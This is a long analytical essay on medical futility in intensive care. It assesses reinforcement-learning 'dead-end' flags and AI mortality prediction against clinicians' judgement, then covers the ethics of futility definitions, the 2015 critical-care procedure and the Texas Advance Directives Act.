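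*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) identified 973 patients receiving only comfort care in its MIMIC-III cohort and repeated its tests without them. Excluding such patients from DeD's data would show how much its flags depend on decisions to stop treatment, although patients whose doctors limited treatment in other ways would remain.

The study also defines survival loosely. It classifies every patient as a survivor or a nonsurvivor, so someone who died a week after the last entry counts as a survivor. This may inflate the method's false positive count, because a few of those patients could have been beyond rescue and died slowly.

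### How far a red flag is from a dead end

A true dead end has a value of −1 for every treatment, but DeD raises a red flag when the median value across treatments falls to −0.25 and the recovery estimate agrees. Fatemi and colleagues chose that threshold because, judging from histograms of the test patients' values, it gave the fewest false positives and false negatives combined. The published false positive rates come from the same patients, so the rates will probably be higher for new patients.

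The training made death look more common than it was, so a value of −0.25 can't safely be read as a 25% risk of death. Deaths were rare in the records, so the researchers gave the networks more examples by adding two final steps from patients who died to every 62 ordinary steps. Suppose that one patient in ten in a certain state dies at the next step, and that training includes such deaths five times too often. The network would learn from five deaths for every nine survivals, which corresponds to a risk of 36% instead of 10%.

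The networks' tendency to overrate treatments causes an error in the opposite direction. Neither the 2021 paper nor its successor reports how many patients with a median near −0.25 later died, so we can't tell which error is larger.

Fatemi and colleagues checked their flags by asking whether the flagged patients died. A red flag's success at predicting death is not evidence that death was unavoidable, because a good forecast of death under usual care could pass that check equally well. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) produces such a forecast with a closely related method. Like DeD, it gives a reward only at the end of a stay, with no discounting, but it averages over whatever happened next to each patient, while DeD assumes the best treatment at every later step.

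### DistDeD in a second group of patients

Killian and colleagues compared DistDeD with the original method on 6,188 patients with sepsis, all from the medical ICU, of whom 836 died. They used hourly steps and data from MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. The test set contained 1,070 survivors and 167 patients who died.

DistDeD reached an AUC of 0.79, against 0.66 for DeD. The paper calls this a 20% improvement, which is roughly the relative increase in AUC and does not mean that DistDeD detected 20% more patients. The test counted a patient as flagged if a flag appeared at any time in the record, including the final hours. This is easier than forecasting from the first day, so the result does not show that DistDeD performs better than the SOFA-2 score, which had a first-day AUC of 0.72 among Swedish patients with sepsis.

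The worst-case idea accounts for less of the improvement over DeD than you would expect from the name DistDeD. Adding only the penalty on poorly supported treatments to DeD raised the AUC to 0.77, and so did estimating the whole range of outcomes without the penalty. Each change alone produced more than four-fifths of the gain, and adding the range of outcomes to the penalty raised the AUC by only about 0.02. When the penalty was too heavy, DistDeD performed worse than DeD.

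A further test makes the 0.79 look fragile. Killian and colleagues retrained DistDeD on smaller samples of the training patients:

| Share of training patients used | DistDeD | DeD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

DistDeD had the higher AUC at every training-set size, which is good evidence that it ranks these patients better. But going from 10% of the patients to 75% raised its AUC by only 0.02, while adding the last quarter raised it by 0.09. Gains from more data rarely follow that pattern. One possible explanation is that the researchers had tuned the settings for the full set, over 100 trials. The main text calls DistDeD's 0.79 a mean, but the appendix describes it as the best result across the settings of α, the share of worst outcomes that DistDeD averages. If it is the best, the researchers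 picked it using the test patients, which overstates DistDeD's performance a little.

The abstract's other headline is that DistDeD warned 10 hours earlier on average. It did so for survivors as well, and by a very similar margin. Its flags also reached many more people, as the share of patients with at least one flag shows:

| Method | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| DeD, yellow-flag thresholds | 41% | 11% |
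| DistDeD, α = 1 | 58% | 16% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 77% | 34% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 91% | 70% |

With α at 0.1, DistDeD missed few deaths, but it also flagged most of the people who lived. As with Life-Gate, the earlier warnings could be due only to a more sensitive alarm. A fairer test would set both methods to flag the same share of survivors and compare their timing. Killian and colleagues did compare detection across the whole range of thresholds, and DistDeD caught more deaths for a given share of survivors flagged.

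Killian and colleagues were surprised that nearly 60% of the patients who died never received a flag from DeD, the original method, even at its looser thresholds.

### Septic shock, and the missing outside test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning*, applied DeD to 7,792 patients with septic shock, meaning that they needed vasopressors to maintain their blood pressure and had raised lactate in their blood. These patients were much sicker than the 2021 group, and 24.7% died in hospital. The test set contained 1,169 survivors and 390 patients who died. The share of treatments with a flag was:

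| Hours before the end of the record | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 24 | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 19.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern resembles the 2021 results, which is reassuring, although Yang and colleagues also set their thresholds using the test patients. Their thresholds, −0.16 for death and 0.84 for recovery, were considerably looser than the 2021 red flag. Twenty-four hours before the end, DeD flagged 8.3% of the treatments given to patients who died, compared with 12.2% in the earlier study, even though sicker patients and looser thresholds should have produced many more flags. A value of −0.16 or −0.25 evidently does not indicate the same danger each time someone trains the networks, so a hospital could not just adopt the published thresholds.

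Yang and colleagues also describe a patient who worsened rapidly after a high dose of vasopressor, around the time the alarm went off. They take this as a sign that the method could warn of risky treatments. But doctors had given the dose because the patient's blood pressure was dropping dangerously, so the illness could explain both the dose and the decline.

All three studies used records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the years covered by the two databases overlap. Fatemi and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not test the method at another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it advises against. They also did not examine whether the method works equally well for different groups of patients. Microsoft says nobody on the project studied how the flags affect doctors' care or patients' outcomes.

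In 2023 Killian and colleagues wrote that they were working with clinicians to apply DistDeD to real healthcare problems. Killian's project page, *safety critical offline rl*, still listed only the 2021 and 2023 papers in April 2026. The page mentions diabetes as a possible use but cites no study of it. Non-exhaustive searches up to late 2026 found no test of either method at another hospital, no prospective trial and no published use in another disease.

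## The view that better prediction would make futility decisions fairer

Doctors judge treatment futile every day, with or without AI, and they often disagree about when it is. *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions*, a study based on 2024 interviews with 18 US doctors and nurses, describes considerable variation between hospitals in decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Patients' preferences alone do not explain this variation. The clinicians interviewed also knew little about their own hospitals' policies on these decisions.

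Doctors' forecasts vary too. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of research on severe brain injury, includes a survey in which doctors with experience of rehabilitation medicine were more likely than other doctors to expect a good outcome and to choose to continue treatment. Another study in the review found that doctors most often withdraw treatment because they expect a poor outcome. Whether a patient lives may therefore depend on which doctor is on duty. Supporters of better prediction think this is unfair and that AI could reduce the unfairness.

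Suppose two doctors would each stop treatment once the chance of survival fell below 5%. If one puts a patient's chance at 2% and the other at 15%, only the first would stop her treatment. An accurate estimate that both doctors trusted would remove the difference. It would not help if both put her chance at 4% but one stops treatment below 5% and the other only below 1%.

### Quantitative futility, qualitative futility and the 100-case rule

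The best-known account of the two kinds of futility is *Medical Futility* (1990), by Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen. It proposes that doctors may call a treatment quantitatively futile, and need not offer it, if it has failed in the last 100 cases. A hundred failures in a row cannot rule out a small chance of success, but Schneiderman argues that medicine never offers certainty and that doctors have to act on experience. Trying a painful treatment to achieve one success in 100 also means inflicting it on 99 people it will not help. Schneiderman presents the number as a basis for reasonable consensus, not as a value-free fact, and accepts that the profession or society might prefer a higher or lower threshold.

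Qualitative futility concerns the difference between an effect and a benefit. A ventilator moves air through the lungs of a permanently unconscious patient, but on this account it does not benefit her, because she can never appreciate what it does. The three also count treatment as futile if the best it can achieve is a life confined to intensive care. Schneiderman considers it compassionate, but not a duty, to keep a dying patient alive until a relative arrives.

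The 100-case rule leaves doctors to decide which cases count. For the invented 71-year-old, they could look at the last 100 patients with sepsis on a ventilator, many of whom will have survived. Or they could look for 100 women in their seventies with a leaking bowel, failing kidneys and rising doses of vasopressor, but perhaps no single hospital has treated that many. Software can learn from thousands of patients who each resemble her in some respects, which is probably the best technical argument for using it. But it produces an estimate, without anyone having seen the treatment fail 100 times in patients like her.

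### What AI could contribute

Prince and colleagues note that doctors will keep making these decisions whether or not anyone settles what futility means, so they ask how AI could help hospitals with each approach already in use.

Better prediction would give a hospital that relies on medical prognosis a more accurate, individualized estimate of each patient's chance of survival. If the profession had already agreed on a chance of survival below which doctors may refuse treatment, doctors could tell more reliably which patients fell below it.

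Some treatment stops because of cost or scarcity. Doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when the real reason for stopping is cost, and an explicit calculation would make this harder to hide. Prince and colleagues suggest ranking patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiplying the two ranks. The formula is crude because ranks ignore how far apart patients are. A patient with a 60% chance of survival ranks one place above the next patient whether the second patient's chance is 59% or 5%.

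For hospitals that rely on a fair procedure, software could list where the family and the doctors agree, where they differ and which of their beliefs are mistaken. This might protect families as well as correct them, because an estimate of the patient's chances could also be used to correct a doctor who overstated the certainty of death. A less convincing model is Family Winner, a program that divides disputed items between divorcing couples according to how much each person says they value them. The choice between keeping a ventilator on, as a family wants, and turning it off, as a doctor wants, can't be divided in this way.

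None of this makes any particular threshold neutral, and Prince and colleagues do not claim it does. They call cut-offs such as 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% arbitrary, and they note that a patient may reasonably want a treatment that will probably fail when the alternative is certain death. They argue that people must choose the threshold and that AI can then help apply it consistently. A hospital might survey its local community about when treatment should stop, and software could compare a dispute with the results to assess whether the family's request was reasonable. However, the survey would show only how common a wish was, and a rare wish can still be reasonable.

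Doctors who work without numbers still apply a threshold. If a doctor stops treatment at an unstated 3%, the family cannot challenge that threshold because they don't know what it is. But much of the gain in fairness would then come from agreeing on a threshold and publishing it, which a hospital could do without AI.

Prince and colleagues also think AI may be less biased than doctors' unaided judgement, and easier to check for bias. They concede, citing a mathematical result, that some unfairness would remain. When groups have different death rates, a system with imperfect predictions generally cannot give a risk figure the same meaning in every group and also make false alarms and missed deaths equally common in each, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

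They support AI only under certain conditions. It must be at least as accurate as the judgement it would replace, and hospitals should test it prospectively and locally, because most of the data used to train medical AI come from the United States. Doctors or courts must keep final responsibility, and no prediction should settle a case by itself. Respect for patients' autonomy may still rule out accurate software if they would rather have a relative decide for them, knowing that the relative is more likely to be wrong.

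Prince and colleagues would accept a sufficiently accurate system even if it could not explain its predictions. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that many futility disputes arise because doctors are not open about what they expect and why they want to stop treatment. They also acknowledge that a prediction that contradicted the doctor's could add a third side to a two-sided dispute. Their review is largely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that AI has made any futility decision fairer.

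### How accurately AI predicts death

AI usually predicts death in intensive care better than standard severity scores do. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 sepsis studies, found 17 direct comparisons, in which AI usually had the higher AUC, though by widely varying margins. However, 65 of the studies were retrospective, and 69 used data derived from the Boston databases also used for dead-end discovery. *HQML-ICU* (2026) warns that some of the highest published AUCs, including one of 0.94 for sepsis, come from data in which researchers had artificially balanced the numbers of deaths and survivals.

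One model covers patients who, like the invented patient, are on both a ventilator and drugs that support the circulation. *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* (2026) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.831 using data from the first 24 hours after both treatments had begun. SOFA-2 did much worse among the sickest Swedish patients, but the two groups differ too much for a direct comparison.

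The argument about fairness depends more on how AI compares with doctors, and few studies have tested that. The most informative is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their agent chooses which of a patient's records to read and then gives a probability of death, using only what was known eight hours after the patient reached the emergency department. Three intensive-care clinicians made the same predictions for 72 patients. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the agent had got wrong, then weighted the results to represent the full group:

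| | Agent's AUC | Range of the three clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.90 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.84 | 0.82–0.89 |

The agent matched the clinicians but did not beat them. It read about half the records and took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while a clinician needed 3.4 minutes. The clinicians worked only from records, whereas at the bedside they could also have examined the patient and talked to the nurses. The study included only three clinicians, too few to show how well clinicians in general would have done.

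These results weaken Prince and colleagues' premise that clinicians' forecasts are often inaccurate. Their main evidence comes from palliative care, and the three clinicians in this study ranked patients well. The agent's 90-day prediction was wrong for 26% of patients in the full group. Among the 72 cases, it was wrong in 33, and at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong in 20 of those. Some deaths may be hard for either clinicians or AI to predict that early. In sepsis, the agent's predictions from 12 hours of intensive-care records were not measurably better than standard scores calculated at 24 hours.

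AI did better against clinicians in a smaller test. López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, trained a model on data from 27,062 patients, including their heart tracings. It reached an AUC of 0.90 for death within 24 hours and 0.86 for death in hospital. They then gave 20 cases to four clinicians, who predicted death in hospital, kidney dysfunction and the use of two treatments. The model did better than the clinician in nine of 16 comparisons, one for each clinician and task, about as well in five and worse in two.

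After seeing the model's probabilities, the same clinicians did better than the model in six comparisons and worse in five. This is encouraging, but seeing the cases a second time may have helped by itself. About 15% of the patients in the data died in hospital, so 20 random cases would include about three deaths, which is far too few to establish whether the clinicians or the model predicts death better.

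Language models, which are trained mainly on text, have produced mixed results:

- *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a Swiss test on patients who had survived the first moments of a cardiac arrest. ChatGPT-4 had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.83 for clinical scores.
- In *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* (2026), the best of five systems built on language models reached 0.78 for death within 28 days from severe pneumonia.
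- *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) adapted two language models to predict intensive-care deaths. They scored 0.776 and 0.784 on a measure similar to AUC, and a conventional statistical model scored 0.753.

López Alcaraz and colleagues also tested GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did worse than the trained model in five of eight comparisons. Developers have released stronger models since, so that result is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

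Even if AI is no more accurate than a good doctor, it could make forecasts more consistent by giving every hospital the same estimate from the same record. Language models can lose this advantage if their answers change with the wording of the question, a problem that Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. Asking a model to reconsider may not help. In *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026), teams of language models revised their estimates for two sets of 1,607 intensive-care cases. The revisions did not clearly improve accuracy, but they changed 761 predictions between survival and death, 757 of them to death. If a hospital used such a system to judge futility, these revisions would make more patients appear hopeless without better evidence.

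A high AUC is also not enough for quantitative futility, which depends on whether a predicted 1% chance of survival is really 1%. López Alcaraz and colleagues found that their model's probabilities generally matched patients' outcomes. But they checked this in ten groups of equal size, and the riskiest tenth would include many patients whose chances of survival were well above 1%.

### Predicting what the patient would want

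Even a perfect forecast of survival would not tell doctors whether the patient would accept the life that treatment could offer. Most patients in intensive care have left no written instructions, so doctors often rely on a surrogate. Research cited by Prince and colleagues found that surrogates guess the patient's wishes wrongly in a third to a half of cases. Prince and colleagues also say that surrogates do no better than chance, but those figures don't fully support this, because being wrong a third of the time on a yes-or-no question is clearly better than chance. One of the studies they cite tested a different question, whether relatives could predict a patient's consent to take part in research.

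A patient preference predictor is software that would make the same judgement. The original idea was to predict a patient's preferences from characteristics such as age and sex. If most women of 71 in similar circumstances refused long-term dialysis, the software would predict that this patient would refuse it too. Critics object that this describes what other people want. Brian Earp, who co-wrote the futility paper, and other researchers have therefore proposed a personalised version, trained on information about the patient or material she had produced, such as her writing. It might also estimate how much weight she would give to her son's opinion or to the software's prediction.

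The personalised predictor is still hypothetical, and Prince and colleagues say research has yet to show how its accuracy compares with that of surrogates. Like surrogates, it would also have trouble with changing preferences. About 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict, so software that predicted exactly what a woman wanted at 65 could be wrong about what she wants at 71.

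Higher average accuracy would also not be enough to make these decisions fairer, because some errors are worse than others. If the software wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, she may die. The opposite error makes her endure treatment she did not want, but her doctors can stop it later. Families often lean towards prolonging life, for reasons that include religious belief, guilt and unrealistic hope, so a predictor could be right more often than they are and still make more irreversible errors. Prince and colleagues recognise this danger and say a patient's future wellbeing should count alongside her predicted preference, especially when the prediction is that she would want less treatment.

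### The Amsterdam system

The system that Thoral and colleagues built predicts doctors' choices instead. Of the 75 doctors they invited from two Amsterdam hospitals, 26 specialists and 10 doctors training in intensive care judged all 25 invented cases. A group of specialists had already worked with experts in choice modelling to agree on 12 factors that might affect a decision:

- the patient's age, frailty, and life expectancy before admission
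- whether she is deteriorating or merely failing to improve, how much she is suffering, and how much longer she is likely to need intensive care
- the expected impairment of her heart, lungs, kidneys, nervous system and digestion afterwards
- whether she or her family would find the expected disabilities acceptable.

Each case combined these factors differently. From the doctors' choices, the researchers estimated how much each factor counted towards continuing treatment or towards a one-week trial, compared with withdrawal. The system adds up the weights to give a score C for continuing and a score T for a trial, while withdrawal always scores zero. The predicted share of doctors who would continue is then

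e^C / (e^C + e^T + 1).

The age levels are 40, 55, 70 and 85, and each step up lowers C by 1.85 and T by 0.97. If the patient or her family would most likely find the disabilities unacceptable, C falls by 3.28 and T by 1.94.

Suppose that the invented patient was slightly frail before her illness but had more than five years to live. She is now deteriorating and suffering severely, and her doctors expect a few more weeks of intensive care. They think she would leave dependent on dialysis, with mild heart impairment, moderate lung impairment and some neurological disability, but able to eat without a feeding tube. Her son says she might accept that. The published weights then give these shares:

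| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70, as described | 11% | 50% | 39% |
| The same, but aged 55 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| The same, but aged 85 | 3% | 32% | 65% |
| Aged 70, disabilities most likely unacceptable | under 1% | 16% | 84% |

The patient's chance of survival is not one of the 12 factors, so even a perfect prediction of death would change the system's output only if a doctor used it to fill in one of those factors. Doctors also supply the forecasts of the patient's later impairments, so any errors in them carry over into the output. The expected length of stay made no detectable difference to the doctors' choices, perhaps because they know how unreliable such estimates are. In *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay* (2025), doctors' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual stay, and software did about as badly, at 0.36.

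Modelling decisions instead of outcomes has advantages. Thoral and colleagues point out that existing databases do not contain the factors doctors use for these decisions, so software trained on records could not learn them. A team can also inspect how much weight the doctors gave each factor. The doctors gave age more weight than frailty, which the researchers had not expected, and the team could discuss whether that was right. Because the system does not learn from deaths, past withdrawals cannot distort it as they distort a mortality model. The system might be most useful to a doctor who was about to withdraw treatment and learned that most colleagues would continue, since that is a good reason to wait and talk to them.

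But the doctors could share the same mistake, and a large majority would then make it look like good practice. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why it shows percentages without recommending a choice. A doctor who reads that only 9% of colleagues would continue may still take it as advice.

The percentages also suggest more agreement than the experiment found. By the published measures of fit, the model typically gave a probability of about 45% to the option a doctor had chosen, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The doctors in training differed significantly from the specialists and gave frailty much more weight, so the system's answer depends on which doctors it includes.

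Doctors are also an unreliable guide to what the public wants. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general population was more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?* (Kadooka, Asai and Bito, 2012) found the opposite in Japan, where 1,134 laypeople were more willing than 401 doctors to provide possibly futile treatment in every case. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing their model with the general population and with intensive-care patients' associations.

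The system could make decisions more consistent without making them fairer. In the worked example, the share of doctors who would withdraw treatment rises from 16% to 65% when the patient's age is changed from 55 to 85 and her frailty, previous life expectancy and expected disabilities stay the same. The doctors may have believed that older patients were less likely to survive, or they may have thought that an 85-year-old has a weaker claim to treatment. Better prediction could confirm or correct only the first belief. The model doesn't show which reason the doctors had, because it records only what they chose.

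## The view that futility is a judgement of value that needs a fair procedure

A perfect forecast would end disputes between doctors and families who insist on treatment only because they expect the patient to recover. Other families accept that the patient will die and still want treatment to continue. In 1992, two years after Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen proposed the 100-case rule, Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued that a doctor who calls a treatment "futile" has already chosen a goal for it and decided what chance of reaching that goal is high enough, and that the word hides both choices. In *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, a set of letters in reply, Solomon, Lewis and colleagues quote Truog, Brett and Frader's complaint that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled".

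Truog (2009), in *Medical Futility*, explains the two choices using the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's description of futility as a debate about "odds and ends". Medical training helps a doctor estimate that a patient has one chance in a thousand, but it does not teach whether that chance is worth taking, or whether life with a moderately severe cognitive disability is worth living.

Truog also suspects that cost often influences the judgement. If a woman with advanced breast cancer believes in vitamin C, few doctors will object to her taking it. Most would refuse to give her high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant, on the grounds that research has shown no benefit. The comparison is not quite fair, because the transplant is also dangerous. But doctors seem to call a treatment futile mainly when it uses a lot of resources.

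### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose everyone rightly believes a forecast, made on Wednesday, that the invented patient will die on Saturday if the ventilator stays on and within the hour if her doctors turn it off. Her son wants it kept on, perhaps because his uncle is travelling to see her, because the family's religion forbids stopping, or because he thinks three more days of his mother's life are worth having. Her doctor thinks it is wrong to keep a dying woman on machines for no medical purpose.

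They agree that the patient is in a dead-end state and that the ventilator can still do what her son is asking for. Since they agree on every fact, better software could not settle the matter.

The doctor might reply that the three days would make her suffer, which is a question of fact. Truog thinks hospitals should be quicker to replace surrogates who insist on painful treatment, but he points out that many patients in these disputes are so deeply sedated or so badly brain-damaged that they are unlikely to feel pain. He also admits to being inconsistent himself, because doctors on his unit assure parents that sedation will prevent suffering, and weeks later they may recommend stopping treatment because the child has suffered so much.

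Some evidence suggests that accurate forecasts leave disputes unresolved. Truog cites a study of more than 4,000 critically ill American patients, 115 of whom had a predicted chance of less than 1% of surviving two months. All but one died within six months, most of them within five days. Stopping treatment immediately would have saved $1.2 million, but most of that money was spent on 12 patients, all of whom had religious convictions against withdrawing treatment. Even forecasts this accurate would not have changed those convictions.

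*Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (Kon, Shepard and colleagues, 2016) reports that 18% of the family members surveyed in one study would continue treatment even if the doctor gave the patient no chance of survival. This may reflect their values, but some may also have doubted the prognosis, since 40% of the family members in the same study did not believe that doctors could accurately predict a zero chance. A better forecast might persuade some of them, if they trusted it.

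People who agree that futility is a value judgement still disagree about whether doctors may refuse treatment. Veatch and Spicer (1993), in *Futile Care*, argue that they should not, and that nearly all these disputes are about whether an effect is worth having. Drane and Coulehan (1993), in *The Concept of Futility*, take the opposite side and deny that patients have a right to demand medically useless treatment. Few people would want a surgeon to operate on demand, but "useless" is hard to apply to the son's request because he and the doctor disagree about what the ventilator is for.

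Truog himself would refuse a family's demand for ECMO when the patient's organ failure cannot be reversed, and he sees no duty to offer it or even discuss it with them. ECMO is a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, and it can keep almost anyone alive for a time. He argues that life on ECMO is essentially life under general anaesthetic, and that it is hard to imagine any values that would justify demanding it. The son's reasons seem to be a counterexample, since someone who wants three days for a brother to arrive could want ECMO for the same purpose. Scarcity may be a better reason to refuse it.

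### Why the attempt to define futility failed

Helft, Siegler and Lantos (2000), in *The Rise and Fall of the Futility Movement*, describe futility policies as an attempt to convince society that doctors could use clinical judgement or statistics to identify futile treatment. They divide the debate into attempts to define futility, attempts to settle the question with outcome data, arguments over whether the patient's or the doctor's autonomy should prevail, and attempts to design a procedure. They counted 134 articles on the subject in 1995 and 31 in 1999. No definition had won general acceptance, though the fall in publications does not prove that the idea was wrong.

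The American Medical Association's *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1999), a report by its ethics council, explains what was wrong with the main candidates:

- A numerical threshold, such as Schneiderman's, counts how often a treatment works, but people do not value a working kidney equally in every condition. Its worth may depend on whether the patient can think and recognise her family.
- A rule against prolonging dying would forbid some things that most people accept, such as keeping a patient alive until a relative arrives or until surgeons can recover organs for donation.
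- Community standards let each community choose for itself, but someone has to decide which community counts and what to do about members who disagree. Hospital standards have some of the same problems.

The council concluded that an objective definition is unattainable, but also that doctors must eventually stop some treatments.

Seventeen years later, Kon and colleagues tried again, writing for the Society of Critical Care Medicine. They call intensive care generally inappropriate when the patient cannot reasonably be expected to survive outside an acute hospital, or cannot reasonably be expected to recover enough brain function to perceive the benefits of treatment. Good forecasts would help in applying this definition.

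The definition comes partly from surveys of what people want, and their answers vary. In one study, 94% of patients with chronic lung disease said they would refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, but only 58% of homeless people did. Kon and colleagues also left out research from Asia and the Middle East because people there tend to have different standards of futility. That was sensible for a mainly American society, but it would have been unnecessary if futility were a purely medical fact.

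They say their definition is neither complete nor binding. Even so, *Admission to intensive care*, a review about very old patients, treats applying it as a specialist medical judgement that creates no duty to admit a patient, whatever the family wants. Doctors reached this standard partly by asking people about their values, but at the bedside it is then treated as a medical finding. Truog, Brett and Frader warned about this kind of step in 1992.

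### The 2015 statement

Bosslet, Pope, Truog and colleagues (2015), in *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement*, set out the procedure that five critical-care societies now endorse for treatment disputes. The online journal Public Discourse (2016) quotes their view that these disputes "also involve contested value judgments" about what treatment is appropriate in advanced illness.

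The statement reserves "futile" for a treatment that cannot achieve its intended physiological effect. The American Thoracic Society's pocket guide to the statement, *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies*, gives examples. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy on withdrawing and withholding* gives another example, an antibiotic used against bacteria known to resist it.

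| Category | Meaning | Example | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futile | Cannot achieve the intended physiological effect | An antibiotic against resistant bacteria | Refuse and explain why |
| Legally proscribed | A law, court precedent or public policy forbids it | An organ transplant that breaks the allocation rules | Refuse and explain why |
| Legally discretionary | A law, precedent or policy lets doctors refuse it | Depends on local law | May refuse, with an explanation |
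| Potentially inappropriate | Has some chance of the effect the patient or surrogate wants, but doctors think other ethical considerations justify refusal | A ventilator for a patient with widespread cancer | Follow the seven steps |

Under these definitions, the invented patient's ventilator is not futile, even though she is certain to die on Saturday. It moves air in and out of her lungs and will keep her alive for three days. At most, it is potentially inappropriate. Even a flawless dead-end flag could not establish that a treatment is futile, because the flag concerns whether anything can prevent death, and futility in this sense depends on whether the treatment has its immediate effect.

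When talking has failed and the request is potentially inappropriate, the hospital should take seven steps:

1. Bring in an expert consultant, who continues the negotiation throughout the process.
2. Give the surrogate notice of the process.
3. Obtain a second medical opinion.
4. Have a hospital committee with members from several disciplines review the case.
5. Offer the surrogate the chance to move the patient to another hospital.
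6. Inform the surrogate of the opportunity to appeal outside the hospital.
7. Carry out the decision.

Kon and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, would allow treatment for a limited period when it serves a reasonable goal. Their example is a woman with terminal cancer who wants to live long enough to say goodbye to a daughter travelling from far away. So the son of the invented patient might get his three days by agreement at the first step.

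When a patient is deteriorating too fast for all seven steps, doctors may refuse a request if they have a high degree of certainty that it falls outside accepted practice, though they should complete as much of the procedure as they can. One of the American Thoracic Society's examples is close to the invented patient. A surgeon refuses to operate on a perforated bowel because the patient has severe liver disease and already needs three drugs to support her blood pressure.

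*Physicians' perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease* points out that the statement does not specify how small a chance is too small. Other critics think the statement gives doctors too much power. Dignitas' *Futility Recast*, a commentary in a bioethics journal, objects that the process still lets a team override a surrogate. The team can do so only after a second opinion, a committee review and a chance to appeal.

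### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association had recommended a similar procedure in its 1999 report, with more emphasis on what happens before a dispute. Before the patient becomes critically ill, doctors, patients and families should discuss what they would consider futile. If they cannot agree later, the hospital brings in a consultant or patient representative and then an ethics committee that gives the patient's side a full hearing.

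If the committee sides with the family, another doctor in the hospital can take over. If it sides with the doctor, the family can look for another hospital. The doctor may stop treatment only if no other hospital is willing to take the patient, and the council warned that the law on this was uncertain. In the case of Helga Wanglie, a hospital asked a court for permission to stop treatment, and her husband successfully opposed the request. In *Gilgunn v. Massachusetts General Hospital*, the ruling favoured the doctors.

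The association has since revised its ethical code, and the current opinion, 5.5, is titled "Medically Ineffective Interventions". The association still holds that futility has no single definition, because its meaning depends on the particular patient's values and goals. It also states that doctors need not provide treatment that, in their best judgement, cannot reasonably be expected to bring the intended clinical benefit or achieve agreed goals. The second part of that rule helps only when the parties have agreed on goals, and in a futility dispute they usually have not.

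### Texas

Texas enacted a procedure of this kind in 1999. Under the original Texas Advance Directives Act, a doctor who refused a family's request had to take the case to the hospital's ethics or medical committee. The family received 48 hours' notice of the meeting and could attend. If the committee agreed with the doctor, the hospital had to help look for another provider and continue treatment for 10 days, after which treatment could stop. A judge could extend the period only if there was a reasonable chance of finding a willing provider, and could not rule on whether the committee was right. Doctors and hospitals that followed the procedure were immune from civil and criminal liability.

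The best-known case is Sun Hudson's. He was born in Houston in September 2004 with thanatophoric dysplasia, a form of dwarfism in which the chest is too narrow for the lungs to work. Most babies with the condition die within hours or days. Texas Children's Hospital put him on a ventilator, and his mother, Wanda Hudson, refused to let doctors stop it. The ethics committee sided with the doctors. The hospital said it had contacted 40 facilities and none would take him. It also paid for his mother's lawyer. In March 2005 a judge found that no other provider was willing to take him and let the hospital stop the ventilator. He died the next day in his mother's arms.

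Supporters of the value objection often cite this case, but Wanda Hudson disputed the facts as well as the value of treatment. She said that her son was normal and only needed time. The case of Emilio Gonzales two years later is a better example, because his family knew that he would not recover and wanted the ventilator to continue anyway. He was 16 months old and had Leigh's disease, which destroys the nervous system. More than 30 hospitals refused to take him. A judge temporarily stopped his hospital in Austin from removing the ventilator, and Emilio died there in May 2007 while still receiving treatment.

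In 2008 Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who had supported the Texas approach as a model for other states, told a presidential bioethics council that the Texas law would probably not last six months, because it did not meet the constitutional standard of due process. The law lasted longer than that, but in 2020 an appeals court found that the mother of Tinslee Lewis, a baby in a Fort Worth hospital, was likely to succeed with a due-process claim. The court ordered the hospital to keep treating Tinslee, who went home in 2022.

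Texas amended the procedure in 2023 through House Bill 3162. Section 166.046 of the state's Health and Safety Code now covers only patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate. Families get seven days' notice of the committee meeting instead of 48 hours, and the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days instead of 10 while they look for another provider. The amendment also requires hospitals to report these cases to the state, and it leaves the immunity in place.

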